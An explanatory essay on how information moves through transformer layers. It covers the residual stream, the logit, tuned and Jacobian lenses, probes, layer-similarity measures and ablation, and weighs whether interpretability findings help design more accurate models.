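# Tracing how information moves through transformer layers, and whether it helps to design more accurate models

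## How information moves through a transformer, and why study it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. Small models have about a dozen layers, and large ones have a hundred or so. Engineers usually judge a transformer by its output, measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen or how many test questions it answers correctly.

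Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal values and learned parameters that produce a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and works only from pairs of inputs and outputs. Much mechanistic research aims at safety, but it may also matter for engineering. By following information from layer to layer, researchers might find a place where it arrives too late, or a layer that adds almost nothing. Can they use such findings to build a more accurate model?

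### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a learned table. From then on, it keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

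Each layer holds two units, or sublayers, and each of them changes the residual stream by adding a vector to it.

The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector there by a learned matrix. To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at each position up to $t$, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is a weighted mix of the values, put through one more matrix:

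$$\text{head}(x)_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V\, x_s$$

The weights $A_{t,s}$ settle which positions the information comes from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what the head copies and in what form.

The other sublayer is a feed-forward unit, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix that shrinks it back to the original length.

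There is also normalisation. Before each sublayer the model rescales the incoming vector to a standard size, and the most common version today, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the standard arrangement, Pre-LN, only the input of a sublayer gets this treatment, while its output goes into the residual stream unchanged. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer out in this form. With layers numbered from 1 and $h_0$ for the embedding, layer $\ell$ computes

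$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_\ell))$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values of both mean better prediction.

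### The residual stream as a running sum

Neither equation overwrites the stream. Each one only adds to it. Write $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention and the MLP of layer $k$ add, substitute each layer's equations into the next, and the stream after $L$ layers comes out as a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

A toy model shows what this buys. Let the text be "The cat sat on the", let vectors have two entries, and let there be three layers and only two candidates for the next token, "end" and "mat". The output matrix scores "end" by the first entry and "mat" by the second. At the last position, the second "the", the stream might develop like this:

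| Step | Attention adds | MLP adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | | (1, 0) |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Layer 2 | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Layer 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 4) |

An attention head in layer 2 could produce the (0, 2) by putting a weight of 0.8 on "sat", whose copied vector is (0, 2.5), and spreading the remaining 0.2 over positions whose copied vectors are zero. At the end, normalisation divides (1, 4) by its root mean square, about 2.92, to give (0.34, 1.37), and the softmax then gives "mat" a probability of 74%.

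Because the stream is a sum, we can easily trace where the preference for "mat" came from. Before normalisation, "mat" leads by 3. The embedding contributes −1 to that lead, layer 1 contributes 0, layer 2 contributes 3 and layer 3 contributes 1. Normalisation divides every part by the same 2.92, so their proportions stay the same. Barez and colleagues similarly justify the usual practice of leaving normalisation out of such accounts on the grounds that, for a fixed input, it mostly rescales every part by the same factor.

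The sum records exactly what each sublayer added, but it does not reliably show what would have happened without that sublayer. Subtracting layer 2's contribution of (−1, 2) gives a final stream of (2, 2), a tie. But that result holds only if layer 3 would still have added (0, 1) after receiving (2, 1) instead of (1, 3). To find out, someone has to change the value and run the model again.

In the toy model, later layers also contribute relatively less. Layer 1 adds a vector 1.4 times as long as its input stream, while layer 3 adds one about a third as long as its own input stream. This is a small-scale example of the residual dilution found in real deep models.

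### A shared channel with limited room

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave this picture its standard form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes its result back through another. In the simplest case, a model has no layers and the embedding goes straight to the output matrix. This model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack", so anything more has to come from what layers write to the stream.

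Since reading and writing are both matrix multiplications, a researcher can multiply one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that rotating the whole vector space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So a single entry of the stream has no fixed meaning, unlike in the toy example. Directions, or groups of directions (subspaces), carry the meaning, and two layers can exchange information in one subspace while other layers use the rest.

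The stream has little room for what the layers write. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are entries to carry their results. What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it by writing its negative, as the MLP of layer 2 does in the table. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads in real models clear the stream this way.

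Their detailed analysis covered only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so their account needed evidence from more complete models. *Talking Heads* provided some by studying how two language models suppress particular items from their context in one task. Earlier layers wrote the relevant features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

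### Across positions and up through layers

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers in the residual stream at each position, and it moves from earlier positions to later ones only through attention heads. For "cat" to affect the prediction after the final "the", the information has to pass through some number of layers at "cat", move to "the" through an attention head, and pass through the remaining layers there.

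Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A head in layer 5 can copy only what the stream at the other position contains after layer 4. If the MLP in layer 20 is the first to add something useful about "cat", heads can move it only from layer 21 onward, and only those layers can use it. As Csordás and colleagues note, the number of layers therefore limits how many successive steps of computation a standard transformer can make before it produces a token.

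### What scores leave out

Engineers can use loss or benchmark scores to choose between two designs, but the scores don't explain why one does better. Csordás and colleagues plotted the benchmark performance of 132 base models against their number of layers and found that deeper models tend to do better, even after controlling for other factors that grow with size. This correlation is equally consistent with extra layers building on the results of earlier ones and with models spreading the same computation over more layers. Knowing which is happening would affect an engineer's decision to add layers or fix the existing ones.

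A good score at one model size also doesn't guarantee a good score at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, did well against the standard transformer on downstream tasks at the smallest sizes but compared less well as the models grew. The standard transformer improved most reliably with scale of the ten, although other designs beat it at many sizes.

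Loss can also be a misleading guide to what a model can do. In the same study, a standard transformer with 738 million parameters and a Funnel Transformer (which shortens the sequence as it goes up the layers) with 2.9 billion reached the same loss, a log-perplexity of 1.61. After fine-tuning, the standard model scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, and the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0.

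Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that architecture work proceeds largely by trial and error, and that its successes may not carry over to larger scales or new domains. They write that knowing what a design choice does inside the model could let researchers rule out many candidates before training them. Their example is Mamba, a non-transformer architecture whose selective state updates they trace to the discovery of induction heads, a copying mechanism in transformers.

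### The case for trial and error

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that trial and error has worked. Even Orgad and colleagues give them evidence, citing a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues in which most citations of interpretability papers did not attribute any change in training, architecture or evaluation to the cited work. They also concede that, for many lines of research, there is no decisive evidence that interpretability works better than the alternatives.

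A good explanation doesn't guarantee a good design. Most published changes to the transformer came with a plausible rationale, but most have failed when someone else tested them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes around one baseline of 223 million parameters, holding training settings fixed and keeping parameters or compute roughly equal. Most gave no meaningful gain. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function in the MLP or RMSNorm in place of layer normalisation, or changes that used more parameters or ran more slowly. A few others that helped had originated in the codebase the team used for its tests.

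To check whether faulty reimplementation explained the disappointing results, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. All six who replied confirmed that the code was correct. To check whether poor tuning was responsible, the team tried 25 more configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Two improved on the initial result. The loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the unmodified baseline's 2.182.

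Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They trained 20 configurations, including the baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens and compared average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They also trained the baseline three times from different random seeds to measure how much the average varies by chance, and concluded that a gain below about half a percentage point can't be distinguished from chance. Six changes nominally beat the baseline and six fell clearly below it. Two of the gains remained after a correction for the number of tests. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters, where all three runs broke down in the same stretch of training.

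All seven of the promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline, though in a different order, so testing at 1.2 billion parameters seems able to separate helpful changes from harmful ones. The choice of measure matters, however, because replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

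AI agents have now made trials much cheaper. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. Each model proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. 24 human experts worked under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

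Agents have also worked on architecture. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), Chen, Ge and colleagues gave them a small language model of about 50 million parameters and up to 100 ten-minute training runs per search. The goal was to reduce one quantity, such as model size or memory use, while keeping prediction quality above a threshold. The most successful search for a smaller model reached 13.2 million parameters. Agents in that track arrived at looped transformers, which apply the same layer weights repeatedly, and added a separately learned scale for the residual update at each pass. Narang and colleagues had found that sharing weights across layers tends to hurt performance, but the agents found a use for it. When a further search combined the agents' discoveries, training loss fell from 2.675 to 2.544 on the same amount of data, and from 2.617 to 2.544 at equal compute. This procedure doesn't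 require an understanding of how information moves through the model.

### What a supporter can answer

The agents' record has limits. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found no component new to the literature, either in those or in some 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Most of the stronger submissions combined known parts. The human submissions were similar: 72% were combinations and none was an invention. The tasks also fit on a single processor and come with a quick, clean score. When the researchers withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human research communities went on to pursue, and concludes that the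 main weakness is in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. A diagnosis of a specific fault inside a model might supply some of what is missing, and an agent could use it as readily as a person could.

The transfer studies are harder for a supporter to answer, because they include designs that came from the kind of reasoning a supporter recommends. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Softpick was the only change that passed the statistical correction and also trained stably at the larger size. Softpick is a variant of softmax, and its inventors report that it removes attention sinks, a peculiarity visible only in attention weights. Its gain of 0.9 percentage points slightly strengthens the supporter's case. Two designs that rework the residual stream did badly. Hyper-connections, which run several streams in parallel, lost 2.0 points, and attention residuals, in which each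 sublayer takes a learned mix of earlier outputs, lost 6.1.

Neither loss is conclusive. Zhao and colleagues could build only a partial version of hyper-connections in their codebase, they did no tuning for individual methods, and the inventors of both designs report benefits in far larger models. Whether the two designs help remains open, and the inventors' own reports aren't enough to count them as successes.

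So far the sceptics have the stronger general argument, because search and scale have produced clear results while interpretability has mostly produced explanations. But the supporters' claim has always been about particular faults and repairs, so it has to be judged case by case. Five questions help to distinguish a real success from a merely plausible explanation.

1. What did the researchers observe, and by what method? A correlation between two internal quantities is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one of them.
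2. Did the observation come before the design, or did it explain the design afterwards? Only in the former case can it have guided anyone.
3. How large was the gain, at what scale, and against what matched baseline? A matched comparison gives the old and new designs equal parameters, equal compute or both, and the same training data.
4. Do later measurements show the fault repaired? A new model can score better with the old fault still in place.
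5. Is the repair what caused the gain? A new design may also bring extra parameters or steadier training, and either could lower the loss without any help from the repair.

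## Reading what each layer carries

The simplest way to study the inside of a transformer is to run it as usual and record the residual stream after every layer. Recording doesn't change the model or its output, and the data from one run can be used for many measurements.

### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The lens applies the model's final step, normalisation followed by the output matrix $W_U$, to the stream after an earlier layer $\ell$:

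$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

This needs no training, and following $p_\ell$ up the layers shows roughly where an answer takes the lead.

Suppose a six-layer model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and has only two candidates for the next token, "Rome" and "Paris". Its stream has three entries. The output matrix doubles the first to score "Rome" and the second to score "Paris". The third stands for "French landmark". Other layers read it, but the output matrix ignores it.

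| Layer | Layer adds | Stream afterwards | Logit-lens probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (2, 0, 0) | 3% |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 18% |
| 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) | 24% |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 4) | 32% |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0) | (2, 4, 4) | 76% |
| 5 | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, 5, 3) | 91% |
| 6 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 6, 3) | 96% |

After layer 4, for instance, the root mean square of (2, 4, 4) is 3.46. Normalisation gives (0.58, 1.15, 1.15), the two scores are 1.15 and 2.31, and the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 76%.

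Layer 2 starts writing the fact that decides the answer, but in an entry the output matrix doesn't read. Layer 4 only converts that fact into a prediction, although the last column alone makes it look as if the model works out the answer there. The rise from 18% to 32% is also misleading, because it comes from normalisation. Layers 2 and 3 add nothing to either candidate, but they make the stream vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the gap between the two scores.

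In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that early layers often decoded to nonsense or to words that were merely of the right kind. A decent guess usually appeared somewhere in the middle, and later layers refined it. nostalgebraist suggests that the method works because two things make the model more likely to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

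One of the post's examples shows the lens's limits. Given a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word very low until the last few layers. The model must have been carrying enough information to copy the word, in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode.

### Lenses that translate first

The logit lens does worse on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. The lens was also systematically biased towards some vocabulary items. In most layers of GPT-Neo, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison,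 the average predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differed by 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues point to two causes. Decoding early amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing, although on average they add something. And the directions that carry a given piece of information drift with depth. Their tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer while the model's own weights stay frozen:

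$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training brings $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is that prediction and not the true next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts the model itself hasn't learned. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens.

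The choice of lens can change what a layer appears to carry. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a learned linear lens. For the part of the model that completes "best" with "worst", the logit lens showed nothing before layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed activity six layers earlier. An engineer who used only the logit lens might wrongly conclude that the information arrives late and redesign the model unnecessarily.

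The tuned lens has its own characteristic error, which is that it can show an answer before the model has computed it. If an early layer contains enough information to predict the final answer, training rewards the lens for predicting it there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer and miss the step.

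Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by measuring the translation instead of training it. Its Jacobian lens uses the average effect that a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ has on the final stream, at the same position and later ones, over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

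If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The Jacobian lens produces meaningful words in layers where the logit lens produces noise, though roughly the first third of the model remains mostly unreadable. It can only identify concepts that have their own token.

### Linear probes

Many properties of a text, such as whether its subject is plural, aren't candidates for the next token. To look for one of these, researchers collect stream vectors from a single layer, label each with the property, and fit a linear classifier called a probe:

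$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

Researchers then measure the accuracy of the linear classifier, or probe, on new examples and repeat the procedure for every layer. A linear classifier can do very little computation, so high accuracy suggests that the layer already holds the property in a simple form. In the Eiffel Tower example, a probe for "French landmark" could succeed from layer 2 on, two layers before "Paris" becomes the top prediction.

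A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. It may pick up a different property that correlates with the labels, or it may memorise the labels when each vector has thousands of entries and there are few examples. One check for memorisation is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see whether it still does well. Even when accuracy is low, the layer may hold the property in a form that no linear classifier can read.

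### How much a layer writes, and in which direction

Other measurements ignore content and compare the vector a layer adds with the stream it adds it to. Csordás and colleagues, who used them on Llama and Qwen models, compute a relative size and a cosine:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert a_\ell + m_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}, \qquad c_\ell = \frac{(a_\ell + m_\ell)\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert a_\ell + m_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

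They interpret a cosine near zero as the layer writing something new, a negative cosine as the layer erasing what is already there, and a positive cosine as the layer strengthening it.

Layer 5 of the example adds (−1, 1, −1) to (2, 4, 4). The lengths are 1.73 and 6, so the relative size is 0.29. The dot product is −2 + 4 − 4 = −2, which gives a cosine of −0.19. The layer weakens "Rome" and the landmark signal but strengthens "Paris", whose probability rises from 76% to 91%. A single cosine can't separate these effects, and the usual reading of this one is that the layer mainly erases. Csordás and colleagues add that new content doesn't show up in the cosine if the same layer is also erasing or strengthening. Models may also pack more features into the stream than it has entries, which makes the features overlap and the cosine harder to interpret.

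Relative size has a similar weakness. A short vector can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that later layers amplify.

To compare the stream at two depths, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angular distance between the vectors $h_\ell$ and $h_m$ after layers $\ell$ and $m$, taken at the last token of a text. It is the angle $\theta$ between them, in radians, divided by $\pi$:

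$$d = \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{h_m^{\top} h_\ell}{\lVert h_m\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

This measure is 0.09 across layer 5 of the example, where 0 means the vectors point in the same direction and 1 means they point in opposite directions. *FinerCut* (2024) points out that two vectors of quite different lengths count as identical if they point the same way, because the measure ignores length.

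Gromov and colleagues used the measure to choose which layers to delete, reasoning that a block of layers that barely changes the stream's direction must contribute little. This held only for some tasks. Llama-2-70B kept answering multiple-choice knowledge questions well until nearly half its layers were deleted, but deleting any layers hurt performance on tests that need more reasoning.

### Comparing layers of different models

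Angles make sense only if both vectors use the same coordinates, and two separately trained models don't. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by asking whether two layers arrange the same texts in the same way. Researchers give both models the same $n$ texts, stack the resulting vectors as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is then

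$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful way to picture it. Make a table for each layer of how similar every text is to every other, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either layer leaves it unchanged. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues, who used CKA to show that networks trained from different random starting points have closely matching layers.

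*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data when there are few texts compared with the number of vector entries. A debiased version fixes this. Shifting only some of the points can also change the score a lot. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes measures that depend only on the order of similarities, which makes them much less sensitive to a few outliers.

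Within a single transformer there is a further trap. The stream after layer 11 contains everything in the stream after layer 10 plus one more term, so neighbouring layers look alike whatever they compute. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how strong this effect is. They combine the CKA scores for all pairs of layers into a single number:

$$D = \frac{L}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\rho(k)}$$

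Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\rho(k)$ is the average CKA between layers $k$ apart. $D$ is $L$ if all the layers are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. They call $D$ effective depth, but it counts distinguishable states of the stream, not successive steps of computation. They prove that even if what each layer wrote were unrelated to what the others wrote, $D$ would be only $2L/(L+1)$, which is less than 2 at any depth. So a score of 1.5 for a 32-layer model is not evidence that 30 layers are idle.

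Fifteen of the 16 models measured scored below even this reference value, mostly because the outputs of different layers are correlated. The size of the shortfall depends on how one treats the first token, whose vector can grow extremely long. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving that token out raised the shortfall from 24% to 41%.

### Attention maps and attention rollout

An attention map plots the weights $A_{t,s}$ in one head or layer, showing which positions each token copies from. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) used these weights to find which layers attend to the words that matter for a task. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B answered commonsense questions, the average weight on the correct option peaked at 0.23 in layer 17 and fell to 0.01 by the last layer. The averages exclude the first token because it attracts so much attention regardless of content.

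A large attention weight can have little effect. The head multiplies the weight by the copied vector $W_O W_V x_s$, so if that vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.8 adds almost nothing to the head's output.

A single map also covers only one hop between positions, although by layer 20 the stream at any token already holds material from many others. Attention rollout tries to follow all the hops back to the input. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what stays in place, and multiplies the layers together:

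$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

In a two-token text where the second token always puts an attention weight of 0.6 on the first, rollout attributes 30% of the second position to the first token after one layer, 51% after two and 97% after ten. The figure rises whether or not the model uses the first token, because attention runs only from earlier positions to later ones and each multiplication shifts more of the total towards the start. Rollout also ignores the MLPs and assumes that attention and the existing stream contribute equally, which measurements of their relative sizes can easily contradict.

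### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a logit-lens prediction, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) plots this entropy layer by layer for nine models and finds that the shape of the curve depends more on model family than on size. In GPT models it starts high and falls smoothly. In Gemma and Llama models it starts low, rises in the middle and falls again before the output. These curves have all the faults of the logit lens, and a low-entropy prediction can be wrong. In the Eiffel Tower example, entropy is lowest at the embedding (0.20 bits, compared with 0.26 at the end), where the lens gives "Rome" a probability of 97%.

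A different entropy describes the vectors themselves. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, stack a prompt's token vectors into a matrix $Z$, compute $K = ZZ^{\top}$ and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and take

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}\,K}\log\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}\,K}$$

This measure is low when the vectors vary along only a few directions. One extremely long vector is enough to make it low, however varied the other tokens are, because that vector accounts for nearly all of the total.

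Mutual information is meant to measure how much a layer's vectors reveal about the correct next token. Chang and colleagues estimate it from two tables of similarities, one for the stream vectors of many texts and one for the embeddings of the tokens that should follow. Each table $G$ is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and has entropy $H(G) = -\mathrm{tr}(G\log G)$. The estimate is

$$I(Z;Y) = H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_Z \circ G_Y)$$

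where $\circ$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. It is high when texts with similar stream vectors also have similar next tokens.

### Stages of processing

These methods give a fairly consistent picture of language models, in which early layers assemble the input, middle layers hold its most general features, and late layers turn them into a prediction. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a four-stage version by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, who studied five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, partly by deleting and swapping layers. The model first joins word fragments into meaningful units, then builds up features, mainly through attention. Next, the MLPs contribute more as features become candidate tokens, and finally the last layers suppress unwanted candidates and adjust the model's confidence. The Jacobian lens fits this outline, showing abstract concepts in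 the middle layers and mostly the next token in the last few.

Skean and colleagues tested the vectors from every layer of several types of model, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the non-transformer Mamba, on 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, vectors from some intermediate layer worked better than those from the last layer. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

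That is useful to anyone who wants text features from an existing model, but it doesn't show that the later layers are faulty. Their function is to predict the next token, and a vector specialised for that may be worse for clustering. Results from image models support this explanation. Accuracy kept rising up to the final layers in four models that don't predict an image piece by piece, but it peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which does.

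Skean and colleagues also found that the entropy of Pythia's token vectors dips in the middle layers, which they interpret as the model filtering out detail. The cause may be simpler, since 2026 work by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues, cited by Gahtan and colleagues, traces the dip and the oversized first-token vectors to the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues, as described by Kowshik and Loftus, found that the middle layers had the highest intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of independent ways in which the vectors vary. Both results can be true, although they seem to conflict, because the entropy compares tokens within one prompt while the intrinsic dimension compares different inputs.

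*The Generalization Ridge* makes a stronger claim about late layers. In the 2026 version, Chang and colleagues trained the 12-layer GPT-2 Small to continue number sequences that go up in equal steps and wrap around at 13, with random numbers mixed in. They then tested it on sequences that wrap around at other values. The accuracies below are for predictions read out after the given layer.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
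|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

They call the peak at layer 10 the generalisation ridge and conclude that later layers memorise the training data at the expense of general rules. The loss of about seven percentage points in the last column gives this some support. The information estimate is much less convincing, because it is practically the same at layers 6 and 12, yet the model answers no questions correctly at layer 6 and most of them at layer 12. The final layer probably rearranges the vectors to suit the output matrix, and a measure based on similarities registers that as lost information.

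Chang and colleagues also froze the weights and trained a single scaling factor for each layer. Factors trained on unfamiliar data gave the last layers less weight than factors trained on familiar data. With Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the factors trained on unfamiliar data raised accuracy on that data from 0% to 21.1%. This is a small example of an observation about layers leading to a change in the model, although the factors were fitted to the same kind of data on which they improved accuracy.

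### Readable but unused

If a later layer reads the stream through a matrix $W$, and a component $v$ of the stream satisfies $Wv = 0$, the layer's output is the same with or without $v$ (apart from a slight effect through normalisation). A probe can still use $v$, because its training can select any direction that predicts the label. At the end of the Eiffel Tower example, the third entry is still 3. A probe could read "French landmark" from it perfectly, but the output matrix multiplies that entry by zero.

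We should expect leftovers like this in a residual stream. The same doubt applies to lenses. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the logit lens to look for intermediate results, notes that a high score shows only that the stream is aligned with the output format, not that the model later uses the value. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the ranking.

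Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens for this problem. They found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output, removed them from the model's stream, and measured how much the model's final prediction changed. Those directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model too. This makes the tuned lens more trustworthy on average, but each reading still needs its own test.

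## Changing a layer to see what depends on it

To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers change it during a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the result with an unchanged run. Depending on the method, they may change a whole layer, one head's output or a single connection, and the replacement also varies.

### Deleting a layer

Ablation removes a component's output by replacing it either with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over many texts (mean ablation). Zero-ablating a whole layer amounts to skipping it, because the residual stream passes through unchanged.

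Suppose a layer adds (10, 1) when the subject is French and (10, −1) when it is Italian. Zero ablation replaces this output with (0, 0), which removes the nationality but also the constant 10. Later layers received that 10 with every training text, so they may make errors just because it is missing. Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, (10, 0), which removes only the nationality.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used zero ablation on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting a layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, generally left 72% to 95% of the original accuracy without retraining. The main exception was the first layer, without which the models' predictions were close to guesswork. Belrose and colleagues similarly found that perplexity rose noticeably only when they deleted the first layer. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer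 works as an extension of the embedding, so that without it every later layer receives input unlike anything in training.

### Measuring the effect on later layers

A small change in the output doesn't mean that the skipped layer did nothing for the layers after it. Csordás and colleagues therefore measure how much each later layer's own update changes. They run a text normally and record the stream $h_\ell$ after every layer. Then they run it again without layer $s$, record the new stream $\bar h_\ell$, and compute for each later layer $\ell$

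$$C(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert (h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}) - (\bar h_\ell - \bar h_{\ell-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

This is the causal score. It is 0 if layer $\ell$ adds exactly what it added before, and 1 if, for instance, it now adds nothing.

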